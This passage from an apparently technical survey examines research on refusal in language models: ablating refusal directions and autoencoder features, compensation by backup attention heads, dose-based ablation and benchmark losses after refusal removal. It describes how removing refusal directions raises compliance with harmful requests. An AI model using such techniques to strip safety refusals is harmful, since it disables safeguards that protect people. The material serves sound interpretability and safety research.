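Each set of features mainly affected its own kind of refusal, which is a double dissociation. There were only 20 prompts of each kind, but a difference as large as 9 changed answers versus none would occur by chance less than one time in 500.

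The result is weaker when measured by what the model disclosed. The refusal rates come from a classifier that detects refusal phrases, but Khindkar and Povarova also had another language model rate compliance from 0 to 5. Removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the other features raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20 points (−0.15 to 0.55). Most of the lost refusals became deflections, in which the model changed the subject without formally refusing. The compliance ratings therefore support only a single dissociation.

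The separation also depends on the layer. At layer 31, removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 and with questions about the model by 0.65. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that this layer represents the language of refusal more than the type of request.

In another test, they added the difference-in-means direction for harm to questions about the model. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused, so the direction affects how it refuses as well as whether it does. Removing the harm features may also have changed the wording of some refusals enough for the phrase-based classifier to miss them.

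The random-feature control probably disturbs the model too little. The autoencoder has about 16,000 features, of which about 91 are active on a typical token. A random set of 250 would include only one or two active features, whereas Khindkar and Povarova chose the targeted features because they were active on the relevant prompts. The control accounts for errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction but not for the size of the disturbance, so the two targeted sets are better controls for each other.

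The angle is harder to interpret than the removals. Both boundaries used the same ten ordinary questions, which tends to raise the cosine, while noise from fitting a boundary to 20 prompts in 3,584 dimensions tends to lower it. Even for harmful requests alone, the fitted direction and the difference in means had a cosine of only 0.68, although both came from the same prompts. Khindkar and Povarova also fitted a boundary directly between the two kinds of refused prompt. It separated them perfectly in cross-validation, so the categories are distinguishable, but their cosine without the shared questions remains unknown. The researchers also removed autoencoder features rather than the two directions whose angle they had measured.

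The experiment compares two kinds of refusal and shows that the model can lose part of one without losing the other. The model refused 0 per cent of ordinary questions throughout, but this does not establish that its answers were still correct. Even a clean double dissociation would not prove that the model has two separate modules, as Plaut showed with a reading network.

### Compensation by later layers

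Removing a component may have little effect because later layers compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer.

When McGrath and colleagues removed some layers, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and certain MLP layers that normally reduced the score of the most likely answer reduced it less. When the removed layer was near the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The researchers therefore warn that a component may be important even if removing it has little effect.

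Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models compensate for the removal of individual attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer, across ordinary training text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct next word's score with how much that score fell when they replaced the head's output. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

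Part of the compensation is a side effect of normalisation, a step that divides the final activation by a measure of its length. Removing a head often makes the activation shorter, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If s is the divisor before removal divided by the divisor afterwards, then

change in score = (s − 1) × original score + s × change in the head's contribution

If the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and s = 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation has restored 0.19 of the 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, but describe the figure as a rough guide.

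Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a larger effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must choose the correct one of two names. Three attention heads contribute much of the model's ability to do this. Removing them lowered the correct name's lead over the other by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

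To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after removing the main heads. Removing a backup has a larger effect once the main heads are gone. Ranking heads by this increase placed a true backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

The control used the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the main heads reduced the success rate to about 40 per cent, no better than guessing. The backups therefore responded to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

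Compensation can hide overlap between safety and capability. If refusal and mathematics share a component but only mathematics has a backup, removing the component would end refusal and leave the mathematics score unchanged. This result would show that refusal can be removed without harming mathematics, but not that the intact model does mathematics without the component. Repeating the mathematics test with possible backups also removed would reveal the overlap.

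### Removal as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent compensation is often an opposing influence that was already present. They studied four chat models judging whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Some later neurons opposed that verdict in the intact model, but did so less strongly when the main neurons' signal weakened.

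To measure this, they varied the signal gradually. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on a matching statement with the opposite answer, setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 is the original signal, 0 is the midpoint between the two answers and −1 is the opposite signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 1 on a false one. Setting it to its average, 3, gives a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −1.5 for the true statement, which is more than a complete reversal, and 1.5 for the false statement, which strengthens the original signal. Zeroing the neuron would push the model towards answering "false" on both statements instead of removing the information.

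Zeroing a refusal direction can likewise disrupt later layers that depend on its usual value. Rushing and Nanda make the broader point that removals can create activations that no input would produce, so the model's behaviour afterwards may reveal little about how it normally works.

For doses between −1 and 1, Ahmad and colleagues found that the effect of a later neuron or direction was approximately a straight line:

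effect = own contribution + γλ

where γ is the strength of its link to the main neurons. Of 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliably non-zero γ, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at other doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

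Geometry also partly predicted the size of γ. The cosine between a main neuron's output direction and a later component's input weights had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the measured strength of the link. Unlike a cosine between two activation directions, this measure includes information about the later layers. But it does not predict whether the later component supports or opposes the signal, and it correlated about as strongly with the component's effect in the intact model.

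### Dormant pathways

Removing or replacing a direction can also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can make a direction look important when it is not. Such a direction combines a part that varies with the feature but does not affect the output, and a dormant part that affects the output but normally stays constant.

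Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but the model would refuse if it rose above 0.4. Neither number normally controls refusal. Erasing the direction (1, 1) changes the activation for harmless prompts from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5), which makes the model refuse. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that this direction normally controls refusal.

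An optimised direction is more prone to this problem than a difference in means. Optimisation rewards any change that produces the desired output, whereas a number that stays constant adds nothing to the difference between two averages. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that some inputs weaken one of their independent directions. This shows that text can affect that direction, although they had optimised the inputs to do so.

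A direction can be a reasonable estimate even if part of it has no effect on later layers. In the example, if the second number normally rose to 1 for harmful prompts, (1, 1) would be a reasonable estimate of the refusal direction even though half of it had no effect. To tell whether a direction is misleading, researchers can check whether the part that affects the output varies on ordinary prompts, and whether the intervention keeps that part within its usual range.

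### Losses that benchmarks miss

A benchmark can detect the loss of an ability only if the model showed that ability on the benchmark before the removal. In tests by Wollschläger and colleagues, the unmodified Gemma 2 9B scored 34.8 on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25. Removing the difference-in-means direction raised the score to 36.1. Because the score had so little room to fall, this result is poor evidence that the model's knowledge was unharmed.

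Arditi and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's practice and tested the chat models without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. Ordinary conversations include these markers, so removal could harm performance there more or less than it did in the tests.

Short questions may also miss small errors that accumulate in longer tasks. If removing a direction adds a 0.5 per cent chance of failure at each step, accuracy falls by 0.5 per cent on a one-step question and by 26 per cent on a 60-step problem, because 0.995⁶⁰ is about 0.74.

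Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found larger losses in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. They tested each model on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Removing a refusal direction lowered the score in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 per cent of the original score. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 would fall about 2 per cent of the time, though this assumes independent comparisons, and tests of the same model are not fully independent.

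Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from other abilities less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Their method may explain some of the difference. They chose the layer where removal most reduced refusals while the answers remained coherent, whereas Arditi and colleagues also selected for small changes in other behaviour. For the benchmark tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged activations over the whole written reasoning, and compared reasoning that led to a refusal with reasoning that led to an answer. The two kinds of reasoning may differ in length and style, so the direction could include features useful for reasoning in general.

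Another of their directions was estimated at the end of the prompt. When it was removed from GPT-OSS-20B, 40 per cent of the reasoning texts did not finish, compared with 2.4 per cent originally. Some repeated themselves endlessly or became gibberish. A refusal count alone would not identify this failure. An unfinished answer contains little harmful content, but it does not mean that the model has refused.

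Researchers could test whether reasoning models have more entangled refusals by applying the same selection rule to a reasoning model and the chat model it came from, then testing both on the same long problems. They would also need to remove a control direction that disturbs the activations as much as removing the refusal direction does, since long reasoning may be more sensitive to any disturbance.
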